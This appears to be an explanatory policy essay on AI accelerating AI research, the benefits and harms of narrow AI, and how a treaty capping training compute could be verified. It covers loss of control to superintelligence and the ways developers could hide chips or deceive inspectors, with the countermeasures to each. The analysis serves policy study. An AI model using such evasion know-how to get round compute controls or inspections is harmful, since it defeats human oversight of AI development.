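AI's share of the change is less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but the figure of about 80% is a guess. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, and it said they were meant to avoid speeding up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on how much AI contributed, which is the most important question. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing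 between safety and capabilities.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR became more concerned during 2026. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models to be low, but thought it plausible that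 those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most information about such risks has come from the companies, so even a heavily redacted outside report is an improvement.

Reports from the people doing the work are less reliable. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI tools had made people three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR suspected that even these figures were too high. Anthropic has reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

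If AI really has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, explains why. Models get better through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires three units from methods:

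1 + 1 = 2 before, and 1 + 3 = 4 now.

Better methods need both researchers and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so tripling that progress requires researchers who work 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra allows for other assumptions and for ideas becoming harder to find, and estimates a speed-up of very roughly ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve.

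The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on how much researchers matter. If their share were a third instead of a half, they would have to work 3³ = 27 times as fast. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain but thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would put Anthropic near the top row of the table of generations. METR's data cover only one year of faster progress, too little to show whether it will compound.

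### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

A large part of AI research is deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming, using eight research problems such as choosing training data for a language model or defending a model against hostile questions. The AI system being tested proposed an experiment in words, and another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it. The tested system then read the results and proposed the next experiment. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours.

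Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions and without AI advice. They took the best human attempt at each problem and asked how much computing each model needed to match it. The strongest of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus and $9,123 for a person. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

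Although the models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they ignored the computing used and looked only at the final scores. Scores relative to the experts had doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

The problems were also tidier than most research, because each had a clear score that the models could check quickly and nobody had to decide whether the problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who could see their scores. With so few problems, the drop might be due to chance. In the attempts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the models were also worse than the best people at telling a real improvement from random variation.

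The researchers had another AI model classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it judged every one to be an adjustment or combination of published methods. It reached the same verdict on all the human solutions, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from the experts. The lack of original ideas may only mean that 40 hours on one chip is too little to produce one, or that good engineering was enough.

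People do better than models on other tests of research judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose projects from research published up to 2025 and compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific methods. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a good idea that researchers had overlooked would score badly. TasteVal avoids this by running the experiments, but it doesn't test how well models choose problems.

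The tests suggest that AI is now very good at improving a system towards a clear target and worse at choosing the target. The first skill may matter on its own, because much of AI development consists of raising a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skill on one chip carries over to experiments on thousands. Better tests may be slow to arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

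TasteVal also tested whether dividing the work among separate systems made it less effective. When one copy of Opus 4.8 proposed the experiments and a second copy ran them, the pair was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts. A single agent doing both jobs was 0.80 times as efficient, which is no real difference, although the single agent cost about half as much. A rule that forced developers to split a research agent into more limited parts might therefore raise their costs without slowing the research.

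All these systems are general-purpose models, so a law that allowed only narrow AI would already forbid them. But if a developer pruned one until it could do little except AI research, it might be unable to write a letter or discuss Roman history, and so could pass any test that defines narrowness by subject. The law would need to name AI research as an exception, as ControlAI's draft does, and judge such systems by what they help to build.

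## What narrow AI can deliver and what harm it can still do

How much people would lose by limiting AI to narrow systems depends on the alternative. Under a strict limit, companies would withdraw ChatGPT, Claude and every other general-purpose model, leaving people with only specialised systems. A freeze would let people keep today's general-purpose models but stop developers from training stronger ones. Without either policy, models will keep improving, so the loss from a limit includes whatever those later models would have done.

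### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold is the usual example of what narrow AI can achieve. In 2020 it competed in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters had worked out but not yet published. Jumper and colleagues (2021) reported in *Nature* that AlphaFold typically placed a protein's backbone to within about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method's error was nearly three times as large. Google DeepMind later released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A chatbot asked for a protein's structure would normally do better to run AlphaFold than to attempt the prediction itself.

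Weather forecasters traditionally use supercomputers to solve equations for the movement of air and heat. Google DeepMind's GraphCast instead learned from about 40 years of past weather, and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Lam and colleagues (2023) reported in *Science* that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as temperature at a given height and number of days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025. AI models still depend on conventional models, which helped to reconstruct the weather records used to train them and usually supply the starting conditions for each forecast.

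Both fields would lose little under a strict limit, because they have plenty of data and a clear measure of error, and their tasks don't require the system to understand a request in ordinary language.

But predicting a protein's shape is only one step towards a medicine. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they don't help patients enough. A company therefore has to test about ten drugs for each one it can sell. If a better understanding of disease raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, it would have to test only about three:

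1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, and 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.

That would save far more time and money than faster laboratory work alone. Specialised models might provide this understanding, or it might require a system that can reason across genetics, physiology and thousands of clinical papers at once. Nobody knows which, so nobody can say how many cures would be delayed by limiting development to narrow AI.

### Mathematics

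Specialised systems led in mathematics for a while. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two of them, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Together they solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The systems spent up to three days on some problems, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

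A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six new problems, a gold-medal score. They read the questions in English and kept to the contest's time limits. Aristotle, a specialised system from Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five, so general models were not clearly better than specialised ones on contest problems.

AlphaProof and Aristotle are also more closely connected to general AI than they appear. Both contain language models, and Google DeepMind used its general-purpose model Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof's training. A strict limit on general AI might therefore have prevented these specialised systems as well.

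The 2026 results concern research problems, which are much harder. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI proof that, under the equations describing fluid motion, a smooth flow can develop a singularity in a finite time. A singularity is a point where the equations stop giving a sensible answer. Mathematicians had tried to settle the question for roughly 90 years. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the company used 10,000 AI agents, which took 88 hours.

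In October the same unreleased model produced results across much of mathematics. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model had something to show for about one in eleven:

372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9%.

Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of use of ChatGPT Pro, a paid product. No one has published comparable results from a specialised system. OpenAI calls the model an "internal frontier model" and doesn't say how general it is, but it is presumably a successor to the company's general-purpose models.

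A freeze would have stopped OpenAI's new internal model but left mathematicians with strong assistants. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares that model with GPT-6 Astra on a selection of open problems. The new model solved up to nearly 48%, about three times Astra's best result. Astra's best was therefore about 16%, which would have astonished most mathematicians a few years ago.

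People can also get further with a weaker model by working with it for longer. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on closely related work. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly with the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, and had their breakthrough in August, three weeks before OpenAI's agents finished.

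OpenAI began after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of these famous problems, so comparing a year with 88 hours is not a fair measure of the difference between the models. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, and says he got no answer. Still, the episode suggests that a freeze would slow mathematics much less than a strict limit would.

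### Medical diagnosis

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, is built from general-purpose models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version in which one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities, and another chooses tests that help distinguish them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the work for errors. The five doctors then agree on whether to question the patient, order tests or give a diagnosis.

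Microsoft tests the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when someone asks the right question or orders the right test. If the file lacks a test result, this model generates a realistic one, since a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model scores the final diagnosis out of five, and a four or five counts as correct.

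The researchers checked for some of the obvious ways these arrangements could go wrong. Doctors reviewed 508 of the replies about patients and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. Doctors also marked 112 diagnoses themselves and mostly agreed with the AI marker. The team held back the 56 most recent cases while developing the system.

The final study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results.

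| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with references | Doctors without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | Not given |

The doctors were generalists working alone, while a hospital would send many of the difficult cases to a team of specialists. The patients were also simulated, so the study doesn't show that anyone would recover sooner. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has given no start date.

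The 2025 figures show how much of the success came from the general model.

| Diagnostician in the 2025 study | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, economical version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Replacing GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with o3, a newer one, raised accuracy by 29 percentage points. Microsoft's instructions for o3 to play five doctors raised it by at most seven more, although the economical version cut the cost by about 70%. Under a strict limit to narrow AI, Microsoft would have no general-purpose model to carry out those instructions.

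Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate study that used a general-purpose OpenAI model without any such panel. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel gave the model the records of real emergency patients at three moments, from arrival to admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. The model read only text, while an emergency doctor can also see that a patient is grey and sweating.

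Some narrow systems have been tested in actual care, which gives stronger evidence than a simulation. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists normally read each X-ray, or screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and helped decide which X-rays needed a second reader. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and that radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Finding more cancers doesn't by itself prove that more women will live.

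All the Swedish system can do is find breast cancer in X-rays. Diagnosing a patient who arrives with a fever and an odd rash requires considering hundreds of diseases and asking sensible questions, and no specialised system has come close to general models at that. A strict limit would therefore keep much of AI's value for reading scans but lose most of its value for diagnosing patients from their symptoms.

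### Paid work

General models have an even larger advantage in jobs that combine several skills. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animated videos, games and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

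When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

A purely specialised system would probably fail nearly all these projects. A program that draws excellent floor plans would still have to understand that the client wants the kitchen to face the garden, and might then have to produce a video tour. Freelancers could keep using specialised programs for parts of the work but would do the rest themselves.

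These figures don't mean that AI could do 41% of all jobs, because the projects are self-contained, unlike most employees' work. Clients also lose time finding out that an agent has failed.

### The cost against each baseline

| Field | Only specialised systems | Today's general models, frozen | Continued progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins and weather | Most of the present benefit | Slightly more, as general models help people use the tools | Better tools, and perhaps a better understanding of disease |
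| Mathematics | Proofs of contest problems and help with checking | About 16% of one set of open problems | Nearly 48% of the same set so far |
| Diagnosis | Reading scans and other bounded tasks | Most of the gains in the 2026 studies | Unknown |
| Freelance projects | Probably very few | About 41% | More |

A freeze would give up benefits that nobody has yet had, while a strict limit would also take away products that hundreds of millions of people use. Opponents of abstention often point to the loss of existing products, but its supporters usually propose something closer to a freeze. The US bill's pause on large systems, for instance, resembles a freeze, though its ban on precursor systems would come much closer to a strict limit because it forbids people to possess them.

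Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human that if people stopped short of superintelligence, "we may lose surprisingly little". He points out that people have barely begun to use existing models, and that some of the most capable systems are narrow ones that need far less computing than a leading chatbot.

This is a plausible claim about a freeze. It would be much weaker as a claim about specialised systems alone, but Aguirre's category of tool AI also includes general-purpose models. The results in mathematics also count against his view that human scientists with better instruments could achieve most of what people want. The world had plenty of mathematicians in 2025, with better instruments every year, but hundreds of the problems that OpenAI's model dealt with in 2026 were still open.

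People can also improve a frozen model without retraining it. Microsoft's system, in which a language model plays the roles of five doctors, made models from several companies more accurate at diagnosis by an average of 11 percentage points. Companies would find many more such improvements over the years, and would have more reason to look for them if they could not wait for a better model. But a frozen model's knowledge would slowly go out of date. Developers could let it look up recent facts, but a model trained on medicine in 2026 might still evaluate research from 2040 poorly.

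The date of a freeze also matters a great deal. If governments had imposed one in October 2025, clients could have given agents 2.5% of freelance projects. Thirteen months later, they could give them 40%. This supports waiting a little before a freeze, but people could make the same argument every year, with models closer to superintelligence each time. We also can't know now how much progress a freeze would give up. If the next models would only raise the score on freelance projects to 60%, a freeze would sacrifice little to reduce the risk of extinction. If they would cure cancer, the size of the loss depends on how we value delay, and therefore on whose lives count.

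### Biological design tools

Limiting development to narrow AI would not make AI harmless. Some narrow systems are dangerous, and a few could do damage on a very large scale.

Biologists use AI models trained on proteins or DNA, called design tools, to invent molecules that do not exist in nature. These tools may lead to vaccines, treatments for cancer and enzymes that break down plastic, but they could also help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Sandbrink (2023) distinguishes this danger from the one chatbots pose. Because chatbots can explain known science to people who lack training, they may increase the number of people able to do harm. Design tools are of little use to beginners, but could let an expert make something worse than any existing weapon.

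A strict limit would therefore remove the general-purpose AI that might teach a would-be attacker, but leave the specialized design tools that experts use. It would also prevent a general-purpose agent from operating those tools for someone who doesn't understand them. These are benefits, but they do nothing about a government laboratory full of experts.

Anyone who wants to turn a design into a molecule usually has to order the DNA, and many suppliers check orders against a list of known dangers. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers, reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that the checking software sometimes failed to recognise. They tested this only on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, they told the suppliers and software makers and helped them improve the checks. The improved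 software caught about 97% of the altered designs that seemed most likely to work.

The computer industry handles security flaws by finding them privately and repairing them before telling the public, and that approach worked here. But the remaining 3% could matter, and better software doesn't help if a supplier doesn't check its orders. Governments could require checks by suppliers and by the makers of machines that produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

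Developers can also make the tools themselves less dangerous. The team behind Evo 2, a large model of DNA, trained it without data on viruses that infect people, animals and plants. As with the filtered language models, someone with the missing data and enough skill could undo this by training the model further. Such retraining is easier with design tools than with leading chatbots, because many design tools are small and universities publish them openly.

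### Cyber, military and surveillance systems

Software could break into computers by itself before useful chatbots existed. In a 2016 contest held by the US Defense Department's research agency, seven automatic systems found flaws in one another's programs, attacked them and repaired their own without human help, but could do nothing else. A year later NotPetya, a self-spreading program that contained no AI and which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, stopped work at ports, factories and hospitals and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

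General-purpose models have made such attacks easier to plan and adapt, so a strict limit would help against them, but it would also take away some of the best defences. In the final of a second US contest in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. All seven systems combined older methods with language models. A country that kept to a strict limit might therefore have to defend its hospitals with weaker tools than those of a criminal gang that ignored the limit.

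Military AI is mostly narrow already. A drone that can recognise a tank and fly into it after losing contact with its pilot needs no opinion about Roman history. A targeting system can be a program that sorts people by a score. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. That would come to thousands of people:

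37,000 × 10% = 3,700.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, a human supervised every decision, but the supervision meant very little. A rule that allows only narrow AI would not have changed anything.

Surveillance does not need very general AI either. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, or about one for every 180 people, plus many informers. Specialised systems that recognise faces on camera and transcribe telephone calls can now do much of that watching with far fewer staff, and governments can buy them from many companies. A general-purpose model would be better at understanding conversations, but a government would hardly need one just to find out who had attended a protest.

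### Persuasion, jobs and concentrated power

Aguirre expects several other harms even if nobody builds AGI. AI that imitates people can run frauds and fill public debate with fake participants. Companies can use AI to tailor entertainment to a single viewer until that person finds it hard to stop watching. Aguirre also expects AI to displace a great many workers over a period of years. The results on freelance projects make that plausible under a freeze. A strict limit would protect most of these workers, but their customers would not get the cheaper services that AI would have provided.

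Aguirre would require AI to identify itself and would require marks on AI-generated pictures and text so that people could trace them. He also wants people to receive some form of basic income, and AI assistants to have a legal duty to put their users first, as lawyers do with their clients. All of this is possible, but he admits that society's failure to control social media "does not bode well".

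Power could also become concentrated without superintelligence. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on its results have asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, because they fear a "two-tier system" in which the companies get far ahead of everyone else. A company could also use private models to get ahead in drug discovery or finance, where being first is worth far more money than in mathematics. A freeze might make this worse if it protected the few companies that already own leading models from new competitors. Aguirre suggests publicly owned AI, payments to the people whose work trains the models, and a national fund that would hold shares in AI companies.

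Specialised systems are usually harder to monopolise because they cost much less to train. After Google DeepMind published AlphaFold, a group led by academics trained its own version from scratch and released it to everyone (Ahdritz and colleagues, 2024). This helps competition, but the same low cost makes a dangerous narrow system very hard to contain. Governments can monitor the handful of companies able to train a leading chatbot, but they have no comparable way to monitor every laboratory that could train a model of proteins.

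### Ordinary regulation and defensive AI

Aguirre's answer to whether people can manage powerful AI tools is "a clear...maybe".

Ordinary regulation of narrow AI will probably work tolerably well for biology and medicine, less well for computer attacks, and badly for weapons. The record of other technologies suggests that its success depends on whether officials can find a point at which to intervene. In biology they can regulate DNA suppliers, because there are few of them and customers have to tell them what to make. Medical AI has to pass through hospitals and regulators who are used to refusing unsafe products. Programs used in computer attacks can be copied without going through a supplier or regulator. An army that wants autonomous drones is part of the government that would have to restrain it. More than 160 countries have joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but the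 United States, Russia and China never did, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave.

Supporters of narrow AI also hope that defensive systems will reduce the danger. Aguirre proposes that governments use AI to rewrite old software so that programmers can prove it secure. This would remove whole classes of flaws, and the defence would not have to improve each time the attackers did. But rewriting millions of programs means understanding what each was for, so it would probably require the general-purpose coding models that a strict limit would forbid.

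Narrow defences work best against a threat that people can describe in advance, such as a known kind of toxin or a tumour on an X-ray. They are less useful against surveillance, because the danger comes from the owner of the surveillance system, and a better system increases that danger.

People could recover from most of the harms narrow AI can cause, unlike a permanent loss of control to a superintelligence. An engineered pandemic comes closest to an exception, because it could kill a large part of humanity before anyone had a vaccine. The AI used to engineer it might only be able to design proteins. Governments that agreed never to build superintelligence would therefore still need compulsory checks on DNA orders, early detection of new diseases, and factories ready to make vaccines quickly.

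## Can a limit be verified and enforced?

Governments that agreed to limit AI would need a way to check that nobody was breaking the agreement. They can't see people writing software, and anyone can copy software in minutes, so most plans focus on the expensive, specialised chips that developers use to train leading models.

MIRI's draft treaty sets out in detail how this might work, although Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses.

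### Training rules in the draft treaty

The treaty's rules for a training run depend on how much computing the run uses.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

Existing models need a separate rule because many people already have copies of them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Governments could not get those copies back, but they could try to stop people from making the models much stronger.

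Suppose a university wants to use 10²³ FLOP to train a model that predicts the properties of new materials. It first gives the treaty's technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the computing needed. Inspectors from the United States and China go to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training starts. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

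The technical body could presume approval for narrow AI systems, such as medical systems or self-driving cars, and even let them exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

### Finding the chips

These rules would achieve little if countries could train models on chips that nobody else knew about. The treaty therefore gives each country 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. People with smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

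Governments would look for undeclared clusters using sales records, satellite images, electricity use and tips from employees. Scher and colleagues think these methods would work well for large clusters and less well for small ones. The table below compares their estimates with the time each cluster would need to reach the amount of computation the treaty bans, if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

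| Hidden H100s | How hard they are to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 4 weeks |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 10 months |

A cluster that intelligence agencies might miss could therefore break the ban within a month. Such a breach is less alarming because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chatbot from 2024, took about three times as much computing as the limit allows. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 80 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

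New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is developing its own supply chain, so the number of factories to watch will probably grow.

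### Training on 16 unmonitored chips

Anyone could keep 16 H100s without declaring them. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work, then in a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds they perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is 20 times the amount at which a training run needs approval. The run would still be illegal without approval, but nobody would be watching the chips. Scher and colleagues discuss the same problem but assume faster computation. In their version, the chips use 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, and half their capacity goes into useful work.

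| Training compute | At 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | On Scher and colleagues' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |

They accept that people could exceed the approval threshold this way. Models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and most people would not spend two years on a run large enough to be banned outright. The approval threshold would mainly govern honest developers. It would affect many of them, since a run of 10²² FLOP costs only about $21,000 if each chip rents for $3 an hour.

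The treaty's limit on retraining existing models looks weaker. Someone could download a leading open model and exceed that limit in ten weeks to six months on chips they never had to declare, provided the chips had enough memory. Many harmful changes, such as restoring knowledge that a model was trained to forget, would take much less computing power.

The technical body could lower the limit to eight chips, which would double all these times. Inspectors would then have to find even smaller clusters.

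### Aguirre's caps on computing

Aguirre would also limit computing, but his thresholds are much higher.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report training | Above 10²² FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training is banned | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Developers must report operation | Large clusters are monitored | Above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Operation is banned | No fixed limit | Above 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

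His reporting requirement starts at ten times the amount of training that the treaty bans. He uses the caps only as a final barrier against superintelligence, and relies on liability and licensing for general-purpose AI below the caps. No model had reached his training cap when he proposed it in March 2025. Developers now rarely publish how much training their models receive, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the newest ones have passed the cap.

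The operating caps are meant to stop a system from thinking far faster than its supervisors. Reporting is required above the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, and the ban applies above about 100,000. The caps cover everything that contributes to an output, so the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem would presumably count as one system.

Aguirre's counting method also makes the training cap harder to evade. If a developer trains a small model on answers from a large one, the small model's total includes the computing used to train the large one.

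He wants the chips to help enforce the caps. Each would contain a secret key for signing messages, and would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep working. It might also connect only to chips on an approved list. The authority could check a chip's location by timing its replies. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time must be within 150 kilometres, because the signal has to go there and back.

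Aguirre accepts that the caps would become harder to maintain. As chips get faster, a limit on speed would apply to ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips. Better training methods might also force governments to lower the limit on total computing.

### Strict liability

Aguirre's other main proposal is to make developers pay for harm. If a system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, its developers would face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any company responsible for the system, and the companies would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and could go to prison in the worst cases.

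Developers could avoid this stricter liability by showing that their system was narrow, weak or passive, or that it was safe and controllable. They could also avoid it by using no more than a tenth of the computing the caps allow. A company that built only narrow AI would therefore face less legal risk, even though the law would not forbid broader systems.

This should work reasonably well for harms a company can afford to pay for, but not for a catastrophe. Suppose that a company is worth $1 trillion and that its next model has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

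1% × $50 trillion = $500 billion.

But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

If a company expects to earn $20 billion from the model, it still has a financial reason to go ahead despite liability. The threat of prison might deter its executives when financial penalties don't, but no court could try them if the model caused human extinction. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent harm on a very large scale. He supports it because legislators could introduce it quickly while they set up a regulator. He would also let judges order a dangerous project to stop.

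### Telling narrow training from general training

A treaty that allows some AI work requires inspectors to find out what the chips are doing. They can most easily detect whether the chips are training a model or running one. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data about changes to its weights, far more than chips that run separate copies for different users. Inspectors could therefore connect groups of chips with slow cables, so that the chips could still run models but large training runs would be impractical. Cameras and regular visits would help ensure that nobody replaced the cables.

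Inspectors would have to read the code and look at the data to decide whether a permitted training run was narrow. Slow cables would not help them decide, because a protein model and a chatbot involve much the same arithmetic. A model trained only on protein sequences will not learn tax law. A model trained on medical journals and doctors' notes is harder to judge because it also learns language, and inspectors might need to test the finished model on unrelated tasks.

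The developer could also show the inspectors one set of data and train on another. To catch this, inspectors could repeat parts of the work and compare the results, a method that the draft treaty includes among its options. Suppose the developer saves the model's weights at 10,000 points during training and records them in a way that nobody can alter later. The inspectors choose 300 of the intervals at random and rerun them with the declared code and data. If the developer cheated in 1% of the intervals, the chance that the inspectors would miss all of them is

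0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

They would have repeated only 3% of the training. In practice they would have to allow for small differences between honest runs, since chips do not always round numbers in the same order. They would also learn nothing from the test about chips the developer had not declared.

Inspectors already have plenty of experience with physical monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Controls built into the chips are much less mature. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 report's estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that a capable government could not secretly defeat, and they had seen little progress since then. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says the existing work still has to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

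Peter Barnett also helped write the treaty, so this assessment is not independent. But the treaty's supporters have a strong reason to want verification to look easy, so their doubts about it are more believable.

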